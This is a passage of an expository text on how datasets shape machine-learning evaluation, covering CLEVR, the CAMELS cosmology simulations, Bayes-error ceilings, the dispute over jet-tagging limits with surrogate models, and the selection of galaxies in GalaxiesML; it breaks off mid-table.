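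Three of the seven datasets are versions of dSprites with one change each. One gives the shapes random colours, one adds noise to the background, and one replaces the background with pieces of Munch's painting *The Scream*. Good settings carried over between the original and the coloured version, but not between the other datasets. Such a comparison is possible only because everything else stayed the same.

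The study also found no reliable sign that disentangled networks need fewer examples to learn a new task. That result is weaker because few of the networks were well disentangled. The percentages also come from data that Locatello and colleagues call toy-like, and could differ for photographs. Knowing the causes does not settle how to score a network. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the longer version of the study, reports that a network that counts as disentangled under one score does not always count as disentangled under another.

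### How CLEVR makes answers hard to guess

A model can often answer a question about a photograph without looking at it. For example, "yellow" is usually the right answer when the question is what colour a banana is. CLEVR, which Johnson and colleagues published in 2017, tests reasoning about pictures where knowing what objects usually look like doesn't help. A program makes the pictures by randomly placing cubes, spheres and cylinders that come in two sizes, two materials and eight colours.

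Another program generates the questions, each with a list of steps that the computer can carry out on its record of the scene. For "How many red cubes are left of the metal sphere?", the computer finds the metal sphere, selects everything to its left, keeps the red cubes and counts them. This makes the answer correct by construction, without any annotators.

Random scenes alone would still leave some answers easy to guess, because most such counts are small. CLEVR therefore groups questions with the same structure into families and discards candidates until the answers within each family are about equally common. Suppose that in one family the answer is 0 for 60% of the candidates, 1 for 30% and 2 for 10%. If the program keeps a sixth of the zeros, a third of the ones and all of the twos, each answer makes up a third of the remaining questions. The best blind guess is then right 33% of the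 time instead of 60%. This filtering is an explicit, deliberate selection function. The program also discards questions with needless clues, such as one that asks about "the cube to the right of the sphere" when the picture has only one cube.

Balancing removes only the regularities the designers thought of. Even with balanced answers, a model can get about half of the yes-or-no questions right by guessing, so a CLEVR score means little without the score of a model that sees only the questions.

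### Simulated universes

Cosmologists want to infer the properties of the universe from maps of its matter and gas. They cannot collect labelled examples, because there is only one universe and nobody knows its properties exactly. The CAMELS project (Cosmology and Astrophysics with MachinE Learning Simulations) therefore simulates thousands of universes with different properties. *The CAMELS Multifield Dataset* (Villaescusa-Navarro, Genel and colleagues, 2021) contains hundreds of thousands of maps and three-dimensional grids from these simulations. Each map covers a region roughly 100 million light years across and shows one of 13 quantities, such as gas temperature or total mass.

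Every map from a simulation with gas is labeled with the six inputs that produced it. Two are cosmological. $\Omega_m$ is the fraction of the universe's content that is matter, and $\sigma_8$ measures how clumpy the matter is. The other four control how strongly exploding stars and black holes push and heat the surrounding gas. Because each map covers a small region, chance also affects what it shows, and universes with different inputs can produce similar maps. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues put all 15 maps of a given property from one universe into the same split, so that a network is never tested on a universe used in training.

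The dataset includes two suites of simulations with gas, IllustrisTNG and SIMBA, each with 1,000 universes in its main set. The suites use different programs to calculate gas flow. Neither can follow individual stars, so each approximates small-scale processes with simplified rules called a subgrid model. Some labels have different meanings in the two suites. For example, the parameter $A_{SN1}$ controls the energy of the winds that blow out of galaxies in IllustrisTNG, but the amount of mass they carry in SIMBA. The two cosmological parameters mean the same in both, so a network that has learned to infer them from one suite should also be able to infer them from the other.

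### Training on one simulator and testing on another

A network trained on maps of total mass from one suite can generalize to the other. Villaescusa-Navarro, Genel and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Robust marginalization of baryonic effects for cosmological inference at the field level* by training one network on each suite and testing each network on both. The table gives the average relative errors.

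| Training suite | Test suite | Error in $\Omega_m$ | Error in $\sigma_8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| IllustrisTNG | IllustrisTNG | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| IllustrisTNG | SIMBA | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| SIMBA | SIMBA | 4.5% | 2.7% |
| SIMBA | IllustrisTNG | 4.3% | 2.7% |

A network trained on simulations with gravity alone failed on the maps from simulations with gas. Gas therefore affects these maps, and the difference between the suites could matter.

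Gas temperature gave the opposite result. In *Multifield Cosmology with Artificial Intelligence*, Villaescusa-Navarro, Anglés-Alcázar and colleagues (2021) trained a network on temperature maps from IllustrisTNG. Its errors on IllustrisTNG maps were 3.5% for $\Omega_m$ and 5.3% for $\sigma_8$, but on SIMBA maps its parameter estimates and their uncertainties were wrong. Even with identical initial conditions and standard settings, gas is much hotter over large distances in SIMBA than in IllustrisTNG because SIMBA's black holes drive long jets. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues also suggest that the network may have learned numerical artefacts of IllustrisTNG, but they did not test this.

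Jo, Genel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robustness Across Cosmological Simulation Models TNG, SIMBA, ASTRID, and EAGLE*, tested whether training on two simulation suites would teach a network to ignore the peculiarities of each. Their network, trained on maps of neutral hydrogen from IllustrisTNG and SIMBA, had errors in $\Omega_m$ of 4.3% and 5.3% on those suites, but 14.1% on ASTRID and 18.3% on EAGLE, which were not in its training data. Its internal features also distinguished maps from the two training suites with an AUC of 0.97, much as classifiers can tell scraped datasets apart.

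Jo and colleagues then penalised the network whenever a second network could identify the suite from those features. This reduced the AUC to 0.53, close to guessing. They report that errors on the unseen suites fell by about 17% for $\Omega_m$ and 38% for $\sigma_8$, but these figures compare just two networks, and the one without the penalty did unusually badly on ASTRID. Its $\sigma_8$ error there was 20.2%, compared with an average of 14.5% over many networks without the penalty. With the penalty, the average was 12.8%, a much smaller gain. For $\Omega_m$ on EAGLE, the average error rose from 16.9% to 17.9%. The penalty did reduce the systematic part of the $\sigma_8$ error by a factor of more than four on both unseen suites, but it also raised the chosen network's $\sigma_8$ error on the training suites from 4–5% to nearly 8%.

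Other work on hydrogen has found similar problems. *Probabilistic cosmological inference on HI tomographic data* (2025) reports an error of 13.2% in $\Omega_m$ when the training and test suites differ, only about 4 points more than within SIMBA. Accuracy drops less than in Jo and colleagues' experiment, mainly because the network was already less accurate within one suite. *Simulation-based inference from the Lyman-alpha forest 1D power spectrum with CAMELS* (2026) uses the pattern that hydrogen leaves in the light of distant bright objects. Networks trained on IllustrisTNG gave severely wrong answers for SIMBA, because the average brightness differs by 5 to 15% between the suites at early times. After the networks were corrected for this difference, their answers were still biased, much less precise, or both.

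Networks that use the positions and motions of galaxies instead of maps can do better. In *Inductive Biases in Field-Level Cosmological Inference from Galaxy Catalogs*, Baldwin, Genel and Villaescusa-Navarro (2026) tested graph neural networks, which connect each galaxy to its neighbours, and found errors in $\Omega_m$ of about 10% within a suite and 10 to 17% across suites. Simpler networks that treat the galaxies as an unordered set had errors of about 18% within a suite and 25% across suites. The networks used the simulation's exact galaxy velocities, which no telescope can measure.

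This robustness has limits. In *The CAMELS-CROCODILE Simulation Suite*, Nagamine, Oku and colleagues (2026) applied a graph neural network trained on IllustrisTNG to universes with a different subgrid model. The network failed to recover either parameter, and its uncertainty estimates were too small. Most of the failures were in universes with more galaxies than any in the training set. For universes within the training range, the error in $\Omega_m$ was only 1.5 times as large as on IllustrisTNG. Much of the failure therefore comes from applying the network outside its training range, which a user could detect by counting the galaxies.

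### Learning the program instead of the physics

All these suites differ in their physics, so a network could fail on a new suite because the physics changed, even if it had learned nothing about the software. Bayer, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues (2025) ruled out this explanation in *Field-Level Comparison and Robustness Analysis of Cosmological N-Body Simulations* by comparing programs that simulate only gravity. The programs solve the same problem, and their results agree to within a few per cent on the standard measure of how matter clusters at different scales.

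A network trained on 1,000 simulations from a program called Gadget did well on simulations from three of the other programs, but its errors exceeded 20% for both parameters on those from a fourth, Ramses. Ramses uses a finer grid where matter is dense and a coarser one where it is sparse, so its nearly empty regions look smoother. The network had apparently learned to rely on the fine speckle that Gadget produces in such regions, some of which may not be physical. Bayer and colleagues checked whether resolution was the cause by running Gadget itself at twice the resolution, and the network became biased on those simulations too. The program and the physics were the same, so resolution alone can cause such errors.

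Blurring the maps over about six grid spacings, or roughly three million light years, removed the bias for both Ramses and the sharper Gadget runs. It also removed real information, so the network's estimates became less precise.

The result casts some doubt on the successful transfer of total-mass maps between IllustrisTNG and SIMBA. According to Bayer and colleagues, both suites calculate gravity with the same general method as Gadget. The networks in that experiment used the finest details of the maps, and they may have transferred so well partly because the suites share this method. A suite that calculates gravity as Ramses does would be a more demanding test.

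### Choices built into a simulation

Simulated data are sometimes called unbiased, but their designers choose which inputs to run. In CAMELS, $\Omega_m$ varies from 0.1 to 0.5, with every value equally likely. A network trained on these maps $x$ estimates the inputs $\theta$ by weighing two things:

$$p(\theta\mid x) \propto p(x\mid\theta)\,p(\theta).$$

The first factor comes from the simulated physics. The second is how often the designer simulated each input value, which can determine the whole answer if a map contains little information about that input. For one of the black-hole parameters, the network trained on temperature maps could only predict the average of the range the designers chose.

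The designers spread the values of $A_{SN1}$ evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.25 to 4, which puts half of the universes above 1. A linear scale would have put 80% above 1. Neither choice describes how often such universes occur in nature, because there is no such frequency. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues say in their dataset description that many of the universes are far from reality. They made the ranges wide so that the limits would have little influence on estimates near the middle.

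Because $p(\theta)$ is known exactly, anyone can replace it with another distribution by reweighting the simulated universes. But reweighting cannot help a network learn about universes with an $\Omega_m$ of 0.6, because the designers did not simulate any.

Reweighting can't supply missing physics either. The first CAMELS simulations treat neutrinos as having no mass, and their maps contain no telescope noise. Using several simulators helps only with effects that they model differently. Nagamine and colleagues point out that the IllustrisTNG, SIMBA and ASTRID suites model the winds from galaxies in a similar way, and that their designers tuned them to match similar observations. A network that transfers perfectly between all three could therefore still make wrong predictions about the real universe.

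Computing time also limits the supply of new examples. One CAMELS simulation with gas takes about 3,000 hours on a single processor core, according to *FastPM* (2026), so 1,000 of them take three million hours. A cruder, gravity-only program uses 320 to 3,000 times less processor time, depending on its settings. The paper trains a network first on gravity-only simulations and then on CAMELS, but the gravity-only examples come from a process that leaves out the gas.

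Other fields have started to pool their simulations. *The Well* (Ohana, McCabe and colleagues, 2024) combines 16 datasets with about 15 terabytes of simulations of systems as different as sound waves, biological matter and exploding stars. Researchers can use it to check whether a method that works for one physical system also works for others. The failures in CAMELS came to light through a different test, which simulated the same system with several programs.

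Still, a simulation's designers can write down their choices, and others can change them and run the program again. The first CAMELS suites varied six inputs. *Learning the Universe with the 2nd Generation of CAMELS* (2026) varies 35, in boxes with eight times the volume, and Nagamine and colleagues replaced the subgrid model. Nobody can rebuild Tiny Images by rerunning the search engines of the 2000s with a different ranking. Bayer and colleagues could trace a 20% error to grid resolution because they could change the resolution alone.

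## Estimating the best possible score for classifying particle jets

Rerunning a simulator with one setting changed can show why a network fails, but not how well a perfect classifier would do. To estimate that, researchers need the probabilities of the examples as well as the examples. Particle physicists have tried to obtain these probabilities for jets, the narrow sprays of particles produced by high-energy collisions, and they disagree about the result.

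### The likelihood ratio as a ceiling

Suppose a test has to pick out one class, the signal, from another, the background. If an example $x$ has probability $p_S(x)$ under the signal and $p_B(x)$ under the background, its likelihood ratio is

$$r(x) = \frac{p_S(x)}{p_B(x)}.$$

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that the best test accepts the examples with the highest $r(x)$, a result now called the Neyman–Pearson lemma. No other test that accepts the same share of the background, or less, can accept more of the signal.

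When a test may accept only a limited share of the background, it catches the most signal by accepting the examples with the highest likelihood ratio first. Suppose the limit is 1%. Examples of kind A make up 30% of the signal and 1% of the background, a likelihood ratio of 30. Kind B makes up 40% of the signal and 10% of the background, a ratio of 4. Accepting all of A reaches the limit and catches 30% of the signal. If the test accepts B instead, it reaches the limit after a tenth of the B examples, which are only 4% of the signal.

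Two bell curves show what this means for a score. Both have a standard deviation of 1, and their centres are at 0 and 1. The ratio of the second curve to the first is

$$r(x) = \frac{e^{-(x-1)^2/2}}{e^{-x^2/2}} = e^{\,x-1/2},$$

which is above 1 whenever $x$ is above 0.5. If the classes are equally large, the most accurate rule is therefore to answer "second" above 0.5 and "first" below it. This rule is right with probability $\Phi(0.5)$, or about 69.1%, where $\Phi(z)$ is again the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, give the general formula: for centres $d$ standard deviations apart, the lowest possible error is $1-\Phi(d/2)$. Statisticians call this lowest error the Bayes error.

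Knowing the ceiling lets us divide a model's error into two parts. If a network gets 68% right on the bell curves, 30.9 of its 32 points of error come from the overlap of the classes, and a better network could remove only the other 1.1. The ceiling applies to long-run accuracy, so a score on a finite test set can exceed it. On a test set of 1,000 examples, luck typically moves a score by about 1.5 points, so a model could well score 71%.

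### Why ImageNet's errors cannot be divided this way

For photographs, the same calculation requires the probability of each label given the image. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, show how little else it requires. With two classes, if $c(x)$ is the probability that image $x$ belongs to the first, the Bayes error is the average of the smaller probability:

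$$\beta = \operatorname{average\ of}\ \min\{c(x),\,1-c(x)\}.$$

A picture that is a cat with probability 0.6 and a dog with probability 0.4 contributes 0.4 to this average, because the best answer, cat, is still wrong 40% of the time. Calculating the average requires only the probabilities, not a model or the images.

One way to estimate these probabilities is to ask many people to label each picture, as in CIFAR-10H. With too few votes per picture, the estimate of the irreducible error is too low. With only one vote, the smaller share is always zero, so the formula would give an irreducible error of zero. Most images in ImageNet have just one label, so using those labels as probabilities would also give zero for them.

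Collecting many votes per picture does not guarantee an accurate estimate of the Bayes error either. Ishida and colleagues found that a Vision Transformer had reached or nearly reached the Bayes error they estimated from the CIFAR-10H votes. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) shows a case where the method used by Ishida and colleagues estimates a Bayes error higher than the network's test error. A model can beat the true limit only by luck or by overfitting to the test set. A likelier explanation is that people disagree about some tiny, blurry pictures that contain enough information for a network to classify them. If so, the votes measure the limits of human eyesight as well as the ambiguity of the pictures.

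Theisen and colleagues instead trained a generative model on each of several image datasets and calculated the Bayes error of the images the model would produce. They describe the result as the "exact Bayes error of an approximate distribution". For CIFAR-10 it was 2.46%, although a published classifier had an error of 0.3% on the real test images. The generative model must have made the classes overlap much more than they really do, perhaps because it had too few training images. Theisen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no obvious way to tell how close such an estimate is to the truth. Their method also needs so much memory that they applied it only to images of up to 32 by 32 pixels, which rules out ImageNet at its usual size.

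Some of a model's remaining errors on ImageNet are therefore real mistakes, while others come from ambiguous pictures or wrong labels. Researchers can estimate the share of wrong labels by relabelling pictures, but this does not give them the probability of each possible label for each picture.

### Jets and JetClass

At the Large Hadron Collider, protons collide 40 million times a second. Some collisions produce heavy particles, such as the top quark, that decay almost immediately. The detectors record only the particles at the end of the process, usually between 10 and 100 in each jet. Jet tagging means identifying the kind of particle that started the jet. A top quark nearly always decays into a bottom quark and a W boson, and the W boson often decays into two more quarks, so a top jet tends to have three prongs. Most jets begin with a light quark or a gluon, and these form the background.

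Qu, Li and Qian (2022) released a simulated dataset, JetClass, with their paper *Particle Transformer for Jet Tagging*. JetClass has 100 million jets for training, 5 million for validation and 20 million for testing, divided equally among ten classes. One program simulates the production and decay of the heavy particles, a second the cascade of further particles, and a third the detector. Qu and colleagues kept only jets within a stated range of momentum and direction. For the heavy particles, they also required the jet to contain all the decay products. These selection rules are public, unlike the rules an image search engine uses to rank its results.

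JetClass labels each jet by the process that the physicists told the program to simulate. These labels are much more reliable than search words, although Larkoski (2024) points out in *Systematic Interpretability and the Likelihood for Boosted Top Quark Identification* that such classes are well defined only in the first approximation of the theory. As with other detector simulations, each jet could have come from too many hidden histories for anyone to calculate its probability, so the likelihood ratio and the best possible score for JetClass are unknown.

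Physicists measure taggers by their background rejection at a fixed efficiency. Background rejection is one divided by the false-positive rate, and efficiency is the share of signal jets the tagger keeps, typically 50%. For the bell curves, keeping half of the second class means accepting everything above 1. This also accepts 15.9% of the first class, so the rejection is about 6. Taggers need far higher rejection because ordinary jets are so common. According to Qu and colleagues, doubling the rejection can raise an experiment's discovery power by about 40%, as much as running the collider for twice as long.

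The best possible rejection also depends on the tagger's inputs. With all the information in JetClass, including each particle's type and how far its track passes from the collision point, Qu and colleagues' tagger reached a rejection of 32,787 for top jets, mistaking only about 61 of the 2 million ordinary test jets for top jets. The dispute over the limit concerns taggers that receive only each particle's momentum and direction, which makes the task much harder. A rejection achieved with one set of inputs therefore cannot be compared with a limit estimated for the other.

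### The first surrogate

If researchers can't compute the simulator's probabilities, they can replace the simulator with a surrogate, a learned generative model whose probabilities they can compute. *Learning the language of QCD jets with transformers* (Finke, Krämer and colleagues, 2023) introduced one that treats a jet like a sentence and its particles like words. The model is autoregressive, meaning it predicts each particle from those before it, starting with the one that has the most momentum perpendicular to the beam.

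To make the particles resemble words, the researchers sort their momentum and two angles into bins. With 40 bins for momentum and 30 for each angle, there are 36,000 possible particles, apart from special markers. If $t_1,\dots,t_N$ are the particles in a jet and $t_{N+1}$ marks its end, the probability of the whole sequence is

$$p(\text{jet}) = \prod_{n=1}^{N+1} p(t_n \mid t_1,\dots,t_{n-1}).$$

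The model computes every factor while generating the jet, so no one has to sum over hidden histories. Finke and colleagues reported that even a powerful classifier had difficulty distinguishing the generated jets from the originals.

In a study first posted in 2024 and published in 2025, Geuskens and colleagues used this kind of surrogate to look for the limit of jet-tagging performance. They trained one model on JetClass's top jets and another on its ordinary jets, then generated 10 million jets of each class. They then trained several taggers on the generated jets and compared their performance with that of the exact likelihood ratio, which they could calculate from the two models.

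When keeping 50% of the top jets, the best tagger reached a background rejection of about 550 (a false-positive rate of 0.18%), while the optimum was about 3,300 (0.03%). Larkoski estimates that, at very high energies, ordinary pairs of jets are about 500 times as common as pairs of top quarks. In a sample of 1,000 top jets and 500,000 ordinary ones, both the best tagger and an optimal one would keep 500 top jets. The best tagger would also let through about 900 ordinary jets, compared with about 150 for the optimal one.

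Geuskens and colleagues concluded that taggers still fall well short of the limit. They expected some differences between the surrogate and the simulator, but did not think these would change the conclusion.

Their comparison proves that the taggers missed information in the generated jets, whose probabilities are known, but not that the same information exists in JetClass. Pang (2026) objects in the talk *SURFing to the fundamental limit of jet tagging* that the optimum applies only to the generated jets. Theisen and colleagues' result for CIFAR-10 shows that a surrogate can make classes look harder to separate than they are. A surrogate for jets might instead make the classes look easier to separate.

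### A second surrogate

Pang, Faroughy and colleagues (2025), in *SURFing to the Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging*, first built their own autoregressive surrogate with several improvements and found an even larger gap. Over a wide range of efficiencies, the optimal rejection was more than ten times that of OmniLearn, a leading tagger.

They then trained a different kind of surrogate, EPiC-FM, on the same classes of jets. It starts with random points and moves them gradually until they form a jet, without sorting anything into bins. To find a jet's probability, the researchers follow the movement backwards and keep track of how much it stretches or squeezes the space around the points. If a step stretches a line to twice its length, for example, the probability density along it halves. With $u_t$ as the velocity of the points at time $t$, the density of the finished jet $x_1$ follows from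 that of its random starting points $x_0$:

$$\log p_1(x_1) = \log p_0(x_0) - \int_0^1 \operatorname{Tr}\!\left[\frac{\partial u_t}{\partial x}\right]dt.$$

The trace, written Tr, measures how fast the space is expanding. A computer adds up the integral in 300 steps. Using 1,000 steps did not noticeably change the comparison of top and ordinary jets.

For EPiC-FM's jets, OmniLearn's rejection at 50% efficiency was within a factor of two of the optimum. The two surrogates had learned from the same simulated dataset, yet one suggested enormous room for improvement and the other very little. Without the simulator's own probabilities, comparing the two gaps could not show which was closer to the true one.

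### The SURF test

Pang and colleagues' solution, the surrogate reference method (SURF), was to create a case in which they knew the right answer. They treated EPiC-FM's jets as the real data and trained a new autoregressive surrogate on them. Because they could calculate EPiC-FM's probabilities, they knew exactly how separable its top and ordinary jets were and could check whether the new surrogate preserved this separation.

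The optimal rejection was far higher for the autoregressive surrogate's jets than for the EPiC-FM jets it was trained on. Taggers trained on the surrogate's jets reached only about the optimal rejection for EPiC-FM jets, so they missed the extra separation.

| Source of the jets | Best possible rejection | Rejection of trained taggers |
|---|---|---|
| JetClass's simulator | Unknown | Measured |
| First surrogate, by Geuskens and colleagues | Known, about 3,300 | About 550 |
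| EPiC-FM | Known | Within a factor of two of the best possible |
| Autoregressive surrogate trained on EPiC-FM's jets | Known, far above EPiC-FM's | Close to the best possible for EPiC-FM |

Sorting EPiC-FM's jets into bins made the two classes slightly less separable, so the bins are not the cause. Pang and colleagues suspect overfitting. In an extreme case, one surrogate would have memorised its top jets and the other its ordinary jets. Every generated jet would then be a copy from one of two lists, and anyone with the lists could separate the classes perfectly. A tagger without the lists would have to learn them from examples.

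To test this, they trained surrogates on between 100,000 and 10 million jets per class. With fewer training jets, the autoregressive surrogate's optimal rejection rose by orders of magnitude, while EPiC-FM's rose only mildly. OmniLearn, trained on 800,000 generated jets per class, captured some of the increase only when the surrogate had been trained on fewer jets than that. In those cases, the memorised details appeared repeatedly in OmniLearn's training data, so it could learn some of them. This is good evidence that overfitting can produce a false gap, but it is less certain that overfitting explains the whole gap for the largest training sets.

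A small error in a surrogate can greatly change the estimate of the best possible rejection, as Pang and colleagues show with bell curves in ten dimensions. The background is centred at 0 in every dimension and the signal at 1. The distance between the centres is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.16 standard deviations, and the best possible rejection at 50% efficiency is about 1,300. If a surrogate misplaces the centres slightly, at −0.1 and 1.1, the distance becomes 3.79 and the best rejection about 13,500, roughly ten times the true value. Yet the surrogate's signal is still hard to tell from the real signal, with a best possible AUC of only 0.59.

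### How far to trust the second surrogate

The same arithmetic shows how EPiC-FM could understate the best possible rejection. If a surrogate moves the centres towards each other by the same amount, to 0.1 and 0.9, the best rejection falls from 1,300 to about 175. A surrogate can therefore lose most of the available separation even when its examples are hard to tell from real ones.

EPiC-FM's jets are easier than that to tell from JetClass's. In what amounts to the dataset-guessing game, OmniLearn's AUC was 0.67 for ordinary jets and 0.77 for top jets. The best possible AUC for the bell curves centred at 0 and 1 is 0.76, so EPiC-FM's top jets are about as easy to tell from JetClass's as those two curves are from each other. OmniLearn's AUCs are only lower bounds on the best possible, since a better classifier might score higher. For example, its AUC for telling the autoregressive surrogate's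 top jets from the binned EPiC-FM jets was 0.56, while the best possible was 0.64.

A low AUC does not make a surrogate trustworthy either. Pang and colleagues' autoregressive surrogate had AUCs of only 0.56 and 0.60 when they compared its jets with binned JetClass jets, yet its gap was the misleading one. The effect on the limit depends on whether a surrogate's errors push the classes apart or together, which this kind of AUC does not measure.

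The main evidence for EPiC-FM is that OmniLearn performs roughly as well on JetClass as on EPiC-FM's jets, and that both results are roughly equal to the optimum for EPiC-FM's jets. The surrogate has evidently kept the differences between top and ordinary jets that OmniLearn can detect, but it may have lost others. Any gap between taggers and the true limit would come from such undetected differences. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that both EPiC-FM and OmniLearn could miss subtle features of JetClass, but they think the limit is probably not far from what the best taggers achieve.

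SURF gives a strong reason to reject the factor of six as an estimate for JetClass, because it showed that the same type of surrogate overstated the gap where the answer was known. The evidence that almost no gap remains is weaker, because it depends on a surrogate that is noticeably wrong and that nobody can test against the simulator's probabilities.

### Other kinds of jets

In July 2026, one of the first study's authors replied to the criticism. In *The fundamental limit of jet tagging*, Koller and Reyes-González (2026) applied the autoregressive method to jets from W bosons, from Z bosons, and from Higgs bosons that decay into two gluons. As before, they generated 10 million jets per class and compared a tagger with the likelihood ratio of the generated jets. The gap between the two remained large for top jets, but it was much smaller for the other three types and in some cases nearly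 closed.

They suggest that these jets look more like ordinary ones and contain less information for a tagger to miss, whereas top jets have a richer structure. In JetClass, the other three are indeed much harder to tag than top jets. Even with all the inputs, Qu and colleagues' tagger had rejections of only 543 for W, 402 for Z and 123 for these Higgs jets.

But a surrogate's errors would also raise the best rejection by a smaller factor when the classes overlap more. For two bell curves whose best rejection at 50% efficiency is 15, an error of the same size as in the ten-dimensional example raises it to about 60, a factor of four instead of ten. Smaller gaps therefore fit both explanations. The nearly closed gaps do show that the autoregressive method doesn't exaggerate every comparison by a large factor.

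Koller and Reyes-González also show training curves with no sign of "conventional overfitting" for both top and Higgs jets. Pang and colleagues used a broader definition, counting a model as overfitted if it does better on its training jets than on new ones, even while it is still improving on the new ones. The two groups also trained different models, so their findings may not conflict. Koller and Reyes-González accept that the estimated limit can depend on the choice and quality of the surrogate. They decline to give a definitive value and present their results as a comparison between kinds of jets.

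### Estimates without a surrogate

Another way to look for the limit is to train ever larger networks on ever more jets and see where their results level off. Vigl, Hartman and colleagues (2026) did this with JetClass in *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging*. They measured the average cross-entropy over all ten classes, which is 2.30 for guessing and lower for better predictions. For networks large enough to make full use of $D$ training jets, the results fitted the curve

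$$L(D) = L_\infty + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $L_\infty$ is the value that the networks would approach with unlimited data.

With only momentum and direction for up to 40 particles, they found $L_\infty = 0.74$, $B = 5.62$ and $\beta = 0.21$. At 100 million jets, the last term is about 0.12, so the networks should reach a loss of 0.86. Halving that term would take 27 times as many jets. Better inputs help far more than more jets do. With all the features and up to 128 particles, $L_\infty$ is 0.32 and the curve gives 0.42 at 100 million jets, well below the 0.74 limit for the simpler inputs with unlimited data.

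This approach measures the losses of real networks on JetClass and extrapolates from them to estimate the limit. For the simpler inputs, the estimate's 68% interval runs from 0.67 to 0.77, almost as wide as the 0.12 gap between the networks and the estimated limit. The curve also describes what networks of this design learn as data grow, so if JetClass contains patterns that such networks hardly learn at any size, the true limit is better than $L_\infty$. The method therefore avoids the surrogate's errors but could miss the same hidden information as OmniLearn.

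Larkoski started from the theory of quarks and gluons instead of a dataset. He required a top jet to have roughly the mass of a top quark and three hard prongs, one from a bottom quark and the other two with a combined mass roughly that of a W boson. He estimated that about one ordinary jet in 1,000 would meet the conditions on mass and number of prongs, similar to what machine-learning studies had found with momentum alone. But when he simulated jets from bottom quarks, 1.3% met the conditions on mass, over ten times his estimate. His estimate is therefore too uncertain to distinguish between a limit of 550 and one of 3,300.

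Larkoski also derived an approximate likelihood ratio for distinguishing top jets from bottom-quark jets that meet these conditions. Because top and bottom quarks have the same type of strong-force charge, the pattern of further radiation adds little information beyond that in the three prongs. He concludes that energy flow alone cannot separate the two kinds of jet perfectly, though other measurements, such as the jet's electric charge, might help.

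Larkoski's formula describes a simplified version of the problem, but it is derived from theory and does not depend on a simulator's output. He warns that simulated jets may poorly approximate real ones at the level of detail the best taggers rely on. Even an exact limit for JetClass would therefore apply only to its simulated jets, and real jets could be easier or harder to classify.

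## Curated scientific measurements and what remains unknown about them

Real measurements don't depend on how well a simulation imitates nature. But astronomers choose which objects to measure, and their instruments fail on some of them, so a dataset of real galaxies can have excellent labels and still represent galaxies in general badly.

### From a telescope archive to GalaxiesML

The expansion of the universe stretches light on its way to us. A galaxy's redshift $z$ is the fraction by which the wavelength has grown:

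$$z = \frac{\lambda_{\text{observed}} - \lambda_{\text{emitted}}}{\lambda_{\text{emitted}}}.$$

Hydrogen, for example, emits red light at 656 nanometres. If an astronomer finds this line at 984 nanometres in a galaxy's spectrum, the galaxy's redshift is 0.5. Galaxies with higher redshifts are more distant, and their light left them longer ago.

Finding such a line takes a spectrum, which records the light at thousands of wavelengths. An ordinary telescope image records only the total brightness in a few broad bands of colour, so a reddish smudge could be an old galaxy nearby or a younger one much further away. A spectrum can usually distinguish the two, because the lines of known elements appear at fixed wavelengths before the light is stretched.

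*GalaxiesML* (Do, Boscoe and colleagues, 2024) pairs images of galaxies with redshifts measured from their spectra. The images come from a survey with the Subaru telescope in Hawaii, which has photographed over 30 million galaxies through five filters. A model has to predict each galaxy's redshift from its images, with the redshift from the spectrum as the ground truth. This is useful because new surveys will photograph billions of galaxies, far more than astronomers can take spectra of.

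Do and colleagues first queried the survey's archive for galaxies that the telescope had detected in all five filters and that had a reliable redshift. The query excluded images at the edge of the detector and those with saturated pixels, bad pixels or cosmic-ray hits at the centre. This left 801,246 entries. They then dropped entries with redshifts outside 0.01 to 4 or with large redshift errors, and removed duplicates. About 70% of the entries did not refer to a unique galaxy, because the archive can list one galaxy several times. The final dataset has 286,401 galaxies.

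Leaving the duplicates in would have inflated the test scores, because a network could do well on a test galaxy by remembering it from training. The team randomly assigned 60% of the galaxies to training, 20% to validation and 20% to testing. If a galaxy had three entries and one landed in the test set, the chance that at least one of the others was in the training set would be $1 - 0.4^2$, or 84%.

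Do and colleagues hope that machine-learning researchers in general will use GalaxiesML as "an alternative to other imaging datasets", because physical laws connect its images to their labels. They printed the full database query, so anyone can repeat the selection or change one of its conditions.

Some of the documentation is unfinished, though. Where the paper should give the number of galaxies with a spectrum, it still has the placeholder text "sample of objects from step X has Y counterparts". The abstract says the redshifts peak at 1.5, but the appendix says the training set has relatively few galaxies at that redshift. The example networks trained on 71% of the galaxies, while the released training file contains 60%, so their scores are not strictly comparable with those of later models.

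Quality flags do not catch every fault in an image either. Sreejith, Pruzhinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset of artefacts for machine learning applications in astronomy*, searched a different sky survey for unusual objects that had passed the survey's quality check. Of the 1,300 objects their program picked out, 1,127 were artefacts, most often reflections inside the telescope, faulty detector columns and satellite tracks. Because the program selected for unusual objects, this proportion does not measure how common artefacts are overall.

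### Which galaxies have spectra

GalaxiesML contains about 1% of the galaxies in the survey's images, a sample that is far from random. Kremer, Stensbo-Smidt and colleagues (2017), in *Big Universe, Big Data*, explain that a telescope can take spectra of only a few objects at a time, whereas one image can capture thousands. Images can also show objects ten times fainter than those a spectrograph can measure. The redshifts in GalaxiesML come from about a dozen earlier surveys, each with targets chosen for its own purposes. The selection function is therefore the probability that some survey targeted a galaxy, multiplied by the probability that its spectrum gave a usable redshift.

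Soriano, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalization and Uncertainty Quantification of Photometric Redshift Models*, measured how much this matters. They built a second dataset, TransferZ, from a small area of sky that astronomers have observed through about 35 filters, which is enough to estimate a rough redshift without a spectrum, even for faint galaxies. The median galaxy in TransferZ is 4.4 magnitudes fainter than the median in GalaxiesML, or nearly 60 times dimmer. The median redshift is 0.94 in TransferZ, compared with 0.49 in GalaxiesML.

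They trained simple networks on the brightness in the five filters and measured each error as the predicted redshift minus the recorded one, divided by one plus the recorded one. In the table, bias is the size of the median error, and outliers are galaxies with an error above 0.15 in either direction. The results cover redshifts from 0.3 to 1.5.

| Trained on | Tested on | Bias | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
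| GalaxiesML | GalaxiesML | 0.0002 | 5.1% |
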